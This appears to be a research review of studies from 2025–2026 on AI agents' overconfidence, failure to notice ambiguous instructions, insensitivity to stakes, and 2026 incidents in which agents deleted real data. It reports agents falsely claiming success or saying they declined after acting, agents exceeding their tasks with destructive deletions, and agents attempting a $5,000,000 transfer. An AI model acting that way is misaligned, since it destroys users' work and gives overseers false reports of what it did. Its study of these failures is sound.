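*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. After each change was finished, a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could read the code but not run it. The estimates were far too high. With Gemini 3 Pro, they averaged 77%, but only 22% of the changes worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

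The reviewers could barely tell good changes from bad ones. Given one change that worked and one that didn't, they rated the working one higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. Agents that saw only the task and the original code did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewers are less likely to doubt a finished change because it looks plausible. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a neat-looking solution, which failed.

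Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. But the GPT reviewer lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good changes as for bad ones, so the prompt didn't make it better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of the GPT reviewer's original estimates cut the gap to 1 point. The Gemini and Claude reviewers lowered their estimates more for bad changes, which suggests that they found real faults, but these differences could also be due to chance.

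In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut had reported similar overconfidence. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. As failures mounted, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline about half of the contracts and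 its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

This is fairly good news for a threshold rule, because it suggests that an agent with a better estimate of p would make better decisions without further training in caution. But the models got immediate feedback when a contract failed, whereas a user whose agent deleted the wrong database may not find out for weeks, and the agent may never find out.

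Working on a task for longer doesn't reliably improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. When Barkan and colleagues questioned agents during longer coding tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues instead had a separate agent watch the work. With Claude Opus 4.5, the watching agent's confidence fell in 97% of cases, by an average of 46 points when the work later succeeded and 38 when it failed.

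### Wrong reports of success

An agent's report at the end of a task is no more reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 of them, the final records did not match what the task required. The agent still claimed to have finished the task in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. In telecoms the share was only 3%, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result independently.

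Advani identified these cases by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed". A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The method would also catch an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. The customer is misled in both cases, but a wrong cancellation is harder to detect than one that never happened. Checking the database is enough to find a cancellation that never happened. But if an agent deletes `staging_2023` and reports doing so, its report is true, and only the user can say that it should have deleted `staging_2024`.

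Using another model to check the transcript didn't help much. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best AI judge picked out the false one about 65% of the time. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

### Whether agents notice missing information

In October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They took research questions from three benchmarks and removed scope limits, technical terms or stated preferences, the details their three researchers had tended to leave out. Three agents that search the literature and write reports then answered both the full and the shortened questions. Another model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user something, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels closely matched those of human readers on a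 sample of 192 responses.

The table shows the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when a question had lost all three kinds of detail.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, but mainly when a question had lost nearly all its specific details. When a question lacked only its scope, and so still looked complete, the model asked in 1.7% of cases on this benchmark and never on the other two.

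The answers got much worse. Tongyi DeepResearch met 84% of the graders' criteria for the full ResearchQA questions and 33% for the versions with the least detail. But for the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. In one example, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood. A reader who didn't know the question was about tonsillectomy would find nothing wrong with that report.

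The graders marked every answer against the full question, which may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because some people who ask a broad question want a broad answer. The drop in scores measures the harm only for users who had the full question in mind, like the researchers who kept rewording theirs.

In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions when the question is especially unclear, so the assumption may reflect a harder question rather than cause the lower quality. Stating an assumption can still help a user see what went wrong, but the scores didn't measure that.

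### What a warning changes

If agents overlook gaps because nobody has told them to look, a warning should help. In June 2026, Tao, Deng and colleagues tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, using 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. They made one to three steps of each question unclear, for example by replacing a description that fits one film with one that fits several. The agent could ask a simulated user, played by another model, for a clue. They compared a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity with one that warned the agent to watch for it and ask when necessary.

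The main measure of detection, F1, is a score from 0 to 100 that rises when an agent asks about more of the unclear steps and asks fewer needless questions. The warning raised the average F1 across ten models from 45.3 to 64.9, but the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Part of the reason is that four in five questions had at least two unclear steps, so an agent that dealt with one could still go wrong at the next. The searches were also hard without any ambiguity, when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of the questions correctly. Ambiguity cut that to 41%, and the warning brought it back to 53%, less than a third of the loss. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rose from 48.9 to 68.9, but its correct answers slipped from 39.8% to 38.9%.

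In this study, an agent is counted as detecting an unclear instruction only if it asks about the right point. An agent that notices two possible films but picks one without asking is counted as having noticed nothing. The warning may therefore have made the agents more willing to ask without making them better at noticing. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but those questions were the best of any model's.

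The agents' searches suggest that they often do notice. At some unclear steps, they searched repeatedly before guessing. These guesses were right 52% of the time, compared with 57% for guesses made straight away. Tao and colleagues take the repeated searching as a sign that the agent has already found several candidates and is trying to choose between them on its own. The steps that prompted more searching may also have been harder, but the comparison covers only steps that all the models reached.

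### Blanks and second readings

The agents in that study were better at noticing a false statement in a question than at noticing a description that fitted several things. Tao and colleagues point out that a false statement usually conflicts with search results, whereas each candidate for an ambiguous description fits it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in July 2026, using pairs of tasks in which an agent should carry out one and not the other. The table shows how often the model declined the unclear version or asked about it, counting only pairs in which it completed the clear version.

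| Model | A required detail is missing | The action is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 67% |

Each column rests on fewer than 40 pairs, which each model attempted once, so small differences mean little, but the gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are large. A likely explanation is that a missing detail often leaves a blank in the command the agent has to write. If a user asks for a transfer without giving an amount, the agent must either invent one or stop. An ambiguous instruction leaves no blank, because any one reading supplies everything the command needs. "Delete the old staging database" becomes a complete command as soon as the agent thinks of `staging_2023`.

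The same tests give some evidence that noticing an unclear instruction is a different skill from doing the work. Each model was no more likely to succeed on the unclear version of a task if it had completed the clear version, and if anything was slightly less likely. Liu and colleagues also found that later Claude and Gemini models were better than earlier ones at stopping when they should, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Later models in the GPT-5 series completed more tasks but stopped less reliably.

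These companies have released newer models since July 2026. The record is mixed, so nobody can assume that those models notice unclear instructions more often just because they are more capable.

### How context hides a second reading

When an agent acts on one reading of an unclear instruction, it may not have considered another, or it may have considered one and carried on anyway. Su and Cardie tried to separate these two cases in *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026). They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there were Annie films in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

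When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls almost every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones without identifying what is unclear about them.

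Su and Cardie then added relevant Wikipedia passages to each question. The models answered more questions correctly and asked for clarification even less often. The passages made them more inclined to call a question clear, but no better at recognising ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that they can answer the question.

This could happen because a language model chooses each word to fit the text before it. If a search for Annie returns an article about the 1982 film, the model finds an actress's name that answers the question and no mention of the other films. An agent on the staging server could make the same mistake if it found an old note saying "retire `staging_2023` after the migration". Because the note fits the request, the agent may never check whether somebody wrote the same about `staging_2024`. Looking things up is usually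 the right first step, but stopping at the first match can make an agent more confident without making it more likely to be right.

The internal states of some models also suggest that they detect a problem before they answer. *U-Space* (October 2026) compared Qwen3.5's internal state on ambiguous questions with its state on nearly identical clear ones. In one ambiguous question, "it" was three-quarters full and could refer to either a morning van or an evening van. When the researchers translated the difference in internal state into words, they got "ambiguous", "various" and "uncertain".

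*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied mathematical and programming questions that have no valid answer. In models of many sizes, the researchers found an internal signal that distinguished these questions from answerable ones before the model had written anything. This signal had almost no connection to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the first signal, the models became more likely to point out that something was wrong. The result may not carry over to ambiguous instructions, which differ from impossible questions, but it shows that a model can detect a problem and answer anyway.

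Agents can also fail to stop after seeing evidence that they should. In Liu and colleagues' tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that reason in a tool's output.

In the human conversations studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people also usually acted on the meaning they assumed when a reference was ambiguous, and rarely asked about it. Language models given the same exchanges sometimes did ask. Human habits are therefore a doubtful standard for an agent, particularly one that can delete things.

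### What repeated samples reveal

Agents seldom report their uncertainty, so researchers have looked for ways to measure it from their behavior. A common method is to give a model the same request several times and see whether the answers differ. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is uncertain between two answers should sometimes give one and sometimes the other.

The usual measure is semantic entropy. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), from October, describes how to calculate it. A program groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

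H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose an agent considers the staging request ten times and chooses `staging_2023` five times, `staging_2024` three times and `staging_old` twice. H is then 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups, so the agent should ask. If it chooses `staging_2023` all ten times, H is 0.

But H can be 0 even when the request is unclear. The shares measure how often the model picks each reading, whereas p depends on how often users mean it. A model that has learned to take "old" as "oldest" will choose `staging_2023` every time, even if half the people who write that sentence mean the database they just replaced.

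*Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026) shows that this happens in practice. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that was impossible to answer without clarification. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, the most capable of which was GPT-4.1. They scored each measure on how well it identified bad answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the clear questions alone, but 0.44 when the researchers mixed in the unanswerable ones, and the other 15 measures also did worse. The models had usually settled on one reading and repeated it, so they appeared more certain about unclear questions than about clear ones they got wrong. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

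Disagreement between a model's answers can also be a false alarm, because some questions have several acceptable answers. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War will vary its answer when asked to name one. Similarly, an agent asked to name a new test database might suggest ten different names in ten attempts, but it shouldn't bother the user with the choice.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that models compare readings of a question instead of answers to it. Earlier methods had a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and check whether the answers differed. But two readings can produce the same answer when the model knows about only one of them, and two wordings of the same reading can produce different answers. In the new method, the model lists the possible readings and merges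 duplicates, without answering them.

It worked slightly better and used 4 to 26 times less text. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, it rated an ambiguous question as more uncertain than a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method based on answers. Of the three benchmarks, the closest to an agent's work had models turn requests into database queries, and there its advantage was larger, at about 5 points. Still, 63% isn't far from the 50% expected by chance. If an agent relied on this signal alone, it would ask users many needless questions and still often guess without asking.

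A model can't list a reading that doesn't occur to it. *CLAIM* (August 2026) instead looks for disagreement between different models, because one may think of a reading that another misses. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict in advance whether coding tasks would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Those predictions were about ability, but models trained on similar text could also share a habit of reading "old" as "oldest".

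The two kinds of uncertainty also need separate measures. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (June 2026) reports that the usual uncertainty scores don't distinguish an unclear question from one the model cannot answer. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved predictions of a model's errors. An agent needs this distinction to choose what to do, because a user can say which database they meant but usually can't help with a gap in the agent's programming knowledge.

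Unlike the models in most of these tests, an agent with tools doesn't have to think up every reading itself. It can list all the databases on the server, check each name against the user's words, and count the matches. For the staging request, it would find three, however sure the model had been that the user meant `staging_2023`. The count is reliable only if the list is complete, which it wasn't in Zhao and colleagues' retail tests. The agent also can't tell from a list of databases that the user meant "archive" by "delete".

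## Do agents hold back more when a mistake would cost more?

To follow the halting threshold, an agent has to consider L, the loss from a mistake. An agent could perfectly judge its chance of being right and still ignore L, so researchers have to test the two abilities separately. The simplest way is to give an agent the same request twice and change only how much damage a mistake would do.

### How UnderSpecBench varies an instruction

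Ji and colleagues did this in July 2026 with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software. An agent might have to delete stale branches of code, roll back a release on a staging server or silence a known alert. They based every task on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each task, they wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then swapped phrases in and out to produce 31 others, for a total of 2,208 instructions.

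The wordings vary in three ways:

- Clarity of intent has four levels. The clearest wording states the exact action. Vaguer ones drop context and add hints that the system is live.
- Certainty of the target also has four levels. The most certain wording gives an object's full name, while the least certain uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Reach of damage has two levels. The wording places the task either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it.

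The files, tools and correct action stay the same throughout, so if agents consistently behave differently under two wordings, the wording must be the cause.

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness. They also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. The agents could run any command without asking for permission. After each run, a program compared the system with its original state. A run counted as a safe success if the agent had changed only the intended object. It counted as a boundary crossing if the agent had changed a different object, or had done something broader or more destructive than the task required, even to the right object.

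### What the agents did

The table compares the lowest and highest level of each kind of variation, with all five combinations of model and harness pooled.

| What changed in the wording | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, from clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target, from certain to uncertain | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
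| Damage, from low to high | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The agents acted almost as often when the wording warned of serious damage as when it did not. They were somewhat more cautious when the target was vague, but not nearly enough. When the target was least certain, they still acted in about six out of ten runs, and fewer than one in eleven of those actions was safe.

The 8.6% may understate how well agents would guess in ordinary work. If five objects fit a description, an agent that picks one at random will be right a fifth of the time. A lower score suggests that the agents often changed several objects at once, or that the object that looked most likely was often the wrong one. The designers fixed the right answer in advance, and in a real team the object that looks most likely may be right more often.

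Even when the instruction fully named the target, nearly a third of the agents' actions crossed a boundary. Usually the agent did too much, and only 9.6% of the actions touched the wrong object. Asking which object the user meant would therefore not have prevented most of these mistakes.

The paper's abstract says that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

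| Harness and model | Acted, low damage | Acted, high damage | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with action | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 55.8% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% | 27.9% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 60.0% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 32.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 47.4% | 48.8% | 67.8% | 32.6% |
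| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 55.8% | 46.3% |

How the agents compare depends on whether the rate covers all runs or only those in which the agent acted. Haiku in Claude Code and DeepSeek in OpenCode were equally likely to cross a boundary when they acted, but DeepSeek acted far more often, so it crossed one in 46.3% of all runs, against 27.0% for Haiku. Neither column estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the benchmark weights every wording equally and three quarters of the wordings leave some doubt about the target.

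Explicit refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs for any combination. Across all combinations, they rose from 0.5% of runs when the damage was low to 1.0% when it was high. The true share may be lower. A language model labelled the runs in which the agent did nothing, and a person who checked 100 of those labels counted six of the 20 labelled refusals as questions. The low refusal rate would be acceptable if the agents had asked instead, but they asked barely more often when the danger was higher.

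### How much the result proves

Under the threshold rule, an agent should hold back when the target is vague and the damage would be serious, but it should still carry out most dangerous requests that are perfectly clear, even if they mention production. Ji and colleagues' main figures average over clear and vague targets, which could hide some of that caution, but probably not much. The vaguest targets make up a quarter of the wordings, and agents acted on about 60% of them. If agents had stopped acting on those whenever the damage was high, the overall action rate would have fallen by about 15 percentage points, but it fell by only 1.5.

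The pooled rate also gives extra weight to DeepSeek, which barely reacted to the warning. A plain average of the five combinations falls from 58.0% to 55.9%. In three of them, the agent acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often when the damage was high, so agents may hold back slightly, but far less than the rule requires.

A more serious limitation is that only the wording of the request indicated that a mistake would be dangerous. An agent that inspected the system found the same files and services whether the request described it as contained or shared, and might reasonably have trusted what it found over that description. On a real production server, it would probably find customer records, live traffic and other people's recent work. Ji and colleagues also point out that two levels of damage provide a weaker contrast than the four levels used in the other scales.

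The vaguer levels on the intent scale also included hints that the system was live. Haiku acted much less often at the third level than at the second, dropping from 60.9% of runs to 30.7% in OpenCode and from 57.8% to 34.2% in Claude Code. The instructions also lost context along that scale, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. But Ji and colleagues' conclusion that agents react to what is missing, and not to how damaging a command could be, may be too strong for Haiku.

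The agents also worked with confirmation switched off, a setting that tells the harness not to interrupt the user. In many workplaces a person still approves risky commands, and Ji and colleagues warn against treating their rates as a forecast of incidents there. However, people who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them.

Finally, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The study is good evidence that a written warning had little effect on these agents, but weak evidence about how the best current models treat a danger they can detect themselves.

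In the benchmark, how far a change can reach differs from task to task. When agents had to change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file, they exceeded the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Tasks in these two categories work through shared settings, so a change meant for one service can affect all of them. Agents caused unintended damage most often where other people were most exposed to it. This doesn't show that they were less careful there, because a narrow change is harder to make through a shared setting.

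### Why a missing target prompts a question and danger doesn't

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but the potential damage from a mistake had much less effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 42.0% of low-damage runs and 47.1% of high-damage runs, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

Their explanation for the contrast is that an agent needs a missing fact to form a question. With the old staging database, the agent can list the three names and ask which one the user means. If the user says "delete `staging_2023`, which five teams share", the command is complete despite the warning, so an agent that asks only when it lacks information will run it.

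When intent was vague, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness, but in only 49.6% at the fourth. The same explanation would account for this odd drop, since an instruction can be so vague that the agent can't identify what to ask about.

But a question can be worth asking even when the agent has all the facts, because 99% confidence is below the threshold for deleting a database that has no backup. A useful question would mention the other four teams, which the user may have forgotten, because "Are you sure?" gives the user nothing new to consider.

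Ji and colleagues' explanation fits their results, but they didn't test whether the agents simply disregarded the danger. Researchers could test this by giving agents a ready-made confirmation question for destructive commands. If agents used it more often in high-damage runs, that would mean they had registered the danger but lacked a way to raise it, whereas equal use in high- and low-damage runs would mean the warning had made no difference to them.

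### Danger in the request and danger in the evidence

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on AgentAbstain, their set of paired tasks, including more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An agent scores on a pair only if it carries out the task it should and holds back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have and held back on 59.1% of the rest.

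In about half of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, the user wants only a report or an analysis. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't. If they weighed the consequences of acting, the first figure should be higher than the second.

Part of that small gap comes from the scoring. To pass a task that involves a change, the agent has to leave the system alone and also tell the user that it is declining or needs an answer. A task that asks only for a report is scored just on what the agent tells the user. A fairer comparison uses only the messages, and by that measure the agents declined or asked in 63.0% of the tasks with a change and 62.0% of those without.

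This is weaker evidence about stakes than it may seem, because the two groups contain different tasks, and changing something isn't the same as risking serious harm. For example, a stray calendar entry changes a system but does little damage, and a wrong legal briefing could do a lot of damage without changing anything on the server.

Two of Liu and colleagues' eight categories deal with danger more directly. In one, the request or the tools make the high stakes apparent before the agent starts. In the other, a risk becomes apparent only while the agent is working. The table shows how often models held back when they should have, counting only pairs in which they completed the safe version.

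| Model | High stakes apparent at the start | Risk found during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10% | 62% |
| Average of all 17 models | 52% | 72% |

Sixteen of the 17 models held back more often when the risk emerged during the work. Agents may take a danger more seriously when they find evidence of it than when they can only infer it from a request. If so, UnderSpecBench would underestimate their caution, since its environment never changed. But the risks that emerged later may have been more obvious, and both categories are small.

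The differences between models are easier to interpret because every model attempted the same pairs. On the high-stakes tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 held back nearly eight times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Language models therefore don't inevitably ignore the stakes, and a user can reduce the risk by choosing a different model.

Some agents recognised the danger only after they had acted. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have held back), the agent did something it shouldn't have and then told the user it had declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that involved a change. This is worse than a plain mistake because a user who believes the message has no reason to look for the damage.

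A large sum alone didn't stop agents either. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B each tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The agents didn't have to infer L, because the amount was in the commands they wrote.

### What went wrong in the incidents of 2026

Several agents destroyed real data in 2026. We can't tell from these incidents how often agents ignore the stakes, because an agent that stops in time doesn't make the news, but commentators often treated them as proof that agents are reckless. The incidents are more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes lead to deletions. The user's instruction may have been unclear, the agent may have been wrong about the files, or it may have run a faulty command. Asking what the user meant helps only in the first case.

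In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Customers temporarily lost access to their bookings, and the company recovered its data two days later.

Ji and colleagues treat this as a case of an underspecified instruction. On their reading, the user meant the agent to stay within the staging environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. But in an explanation that the company's founder, Jer Crane, made public, the agent wrote, "You never asked me to delete anything," and added that it had deleted the database to fix a mismatch in credentials and should have asked first. If that is right, the agent went beyond its task rather than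 choosing the wrong reading of its instruction, because no reading included a deletion. No user can list everything an agent must leave alone, so a definition of "underspecified" that covered this case would cover nearly every instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder's default, under which an agent without permission to delete should not delete, fits this case better.

The agent may have acted partly on a false belief that the database belonged to the staging environment, but this is unconfirmed. Its explanation is also doubtful evidence, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour will write something plausible whether or not it matches the real cause. In the same message, the agent called deleting a database volume the most destructive and irreversible action possible. It could evidently rank the stakes when asked, much as the models in Su and Cardie's study could recognise ambiguity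 when asked. It had also reportedly broken a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission.

The instruction in September's incident was clear, if the developer's account is accurate. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required rebuilding a test area that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's working files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files instead of about 7,300. The agent had written the cleanup script itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code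 aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*.

The mistake came from a false belief about the file system. Asking which folder to clear would not have exposed it, because the developer and the agent both meant the test area. A trial run probably would have, by listing 55,550 files when the agent expected to delete 7,300. Attention to the stakes would have mattered here, because a trial run is unnecessary before deleting one temporary file but worth the small effort before a script deletes thousands.

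All of this rests on one developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the deletion as alleged and noted that the post had since disappeared. InternetUA and SC Media UK relied on TechRadar's reporting, so their articles don't independently confirm the developer's account.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus, as Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) recounts. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's admission that it had deleted them "through my own carelessness".

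No sensible reading of Baude's request includes deleting a syllabus, though the request may have been unclear about other things, such as whether to edit the old files or save new versions beside them. The cause of the deletion is unconfirmed. The agent may have run a faulty command or wrongly believed that the files were spare copies, and "carelessness" could describe either.

Two incidents in August, both reported by Tom's Hardware, had less to do with misunderstood instructions. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent falsely believed that the user's home directory was a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the cause was an execution error, a collision between variables.

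All five incidents involved Claude models, but Ji and colleagues list earlier ones with Replit's agent and Google's Gemini CLI. The number of press reports about a company's agents depends on how many people use them and how newsworthy the company is, so it is a poor guide to which agents are safest.

The PocketOS case comes closest to an unclear instruction, and even there the agent seems to have exceeded its task. An agent that asked only when it doubted what the user meant could therefore have caused most of these losses. Before running a destructive command, an agent needs to consider p × s, the probability that it has understood the user (p) and that the command will also do what it expects (s). Asking the user raises p, but to raise s the agent has to check its own work, for example by listing what the command will delete.

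Backups could limit the harm, whatever the cause. Baude recovered the notes and the syllabus from Dropbox, but the developer in September kept the project's history in a Git repository on the same computer, and the agent destroyed that too.

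## What questions gain, and what they cost the person asked

A question helps an agent understand its user only if it is about the right thing, the user knows the answer, and the agent acts on it. To measure the gain, researchers take tasks that agents can already do, remove details from the instructions, and compare the agents' results with and without someone to ask.

### How much performance returns

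*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests that human reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. A language model reduced each to a vague summary. Six models then worked from the full text, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played this user and had the full text. In the third condition, the prompt required the models to ask questions, because most otherwise started work without asking any.

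All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions. The largest relative gain was 74%, equivalent to going from 20% of issues to 35%. None of the models did as well as with the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-text rate, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 is better at programming than Sonnet 3.5, but when it asked questions, it solved only slightly more issues, 41.8% against 39.6%. That 41.8% was 61% of its own full-text rate.

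Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training hasn't taught the newer models to change their approach when they get an answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked the user which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for those files anyway.

The simulated user also had more information than most people who report a bug. It had the developers' later discussion of the issue and a list of the files that needed changing, so some of the gain came from facts a real user might not have had.

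When the agents could choose whether to ask, they differed widely in how often they did. When most strongly encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full texts. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly all of both, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to spot missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of a similar set of shortened issues, against 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks. This may be because an agent with no code to write can concentrate on what is missing, while one in the middle of fixing a bug is inclined to press on.

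Newer models still need help deciding when to ask. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tested agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that methods which leave this decision to the model, including Edwards and Schuster's, often miss necessary questions. CONTRA instead generates many possible questions and filters for those whose answers would change the code, which is much the same test as Howard's. With at most five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for all four models tested.

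### How many questions it takes

*LHAW* reports both how many questions agents ask and how much asking improves their performance. The table shows its results on 100 tasks that involve many different tools. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed | Questions per extra task solved |
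|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 7 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions over its 300 attempts and Sonnet asked 186. A user would have had to answer more than twice as many questions from GPT-5.2 for the same gain.

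These gains are larger than a typical user should expect, because the researchers chose tasks that three strong models could already solve, and agents consistently failed half of the shortened versions without the missing detail.

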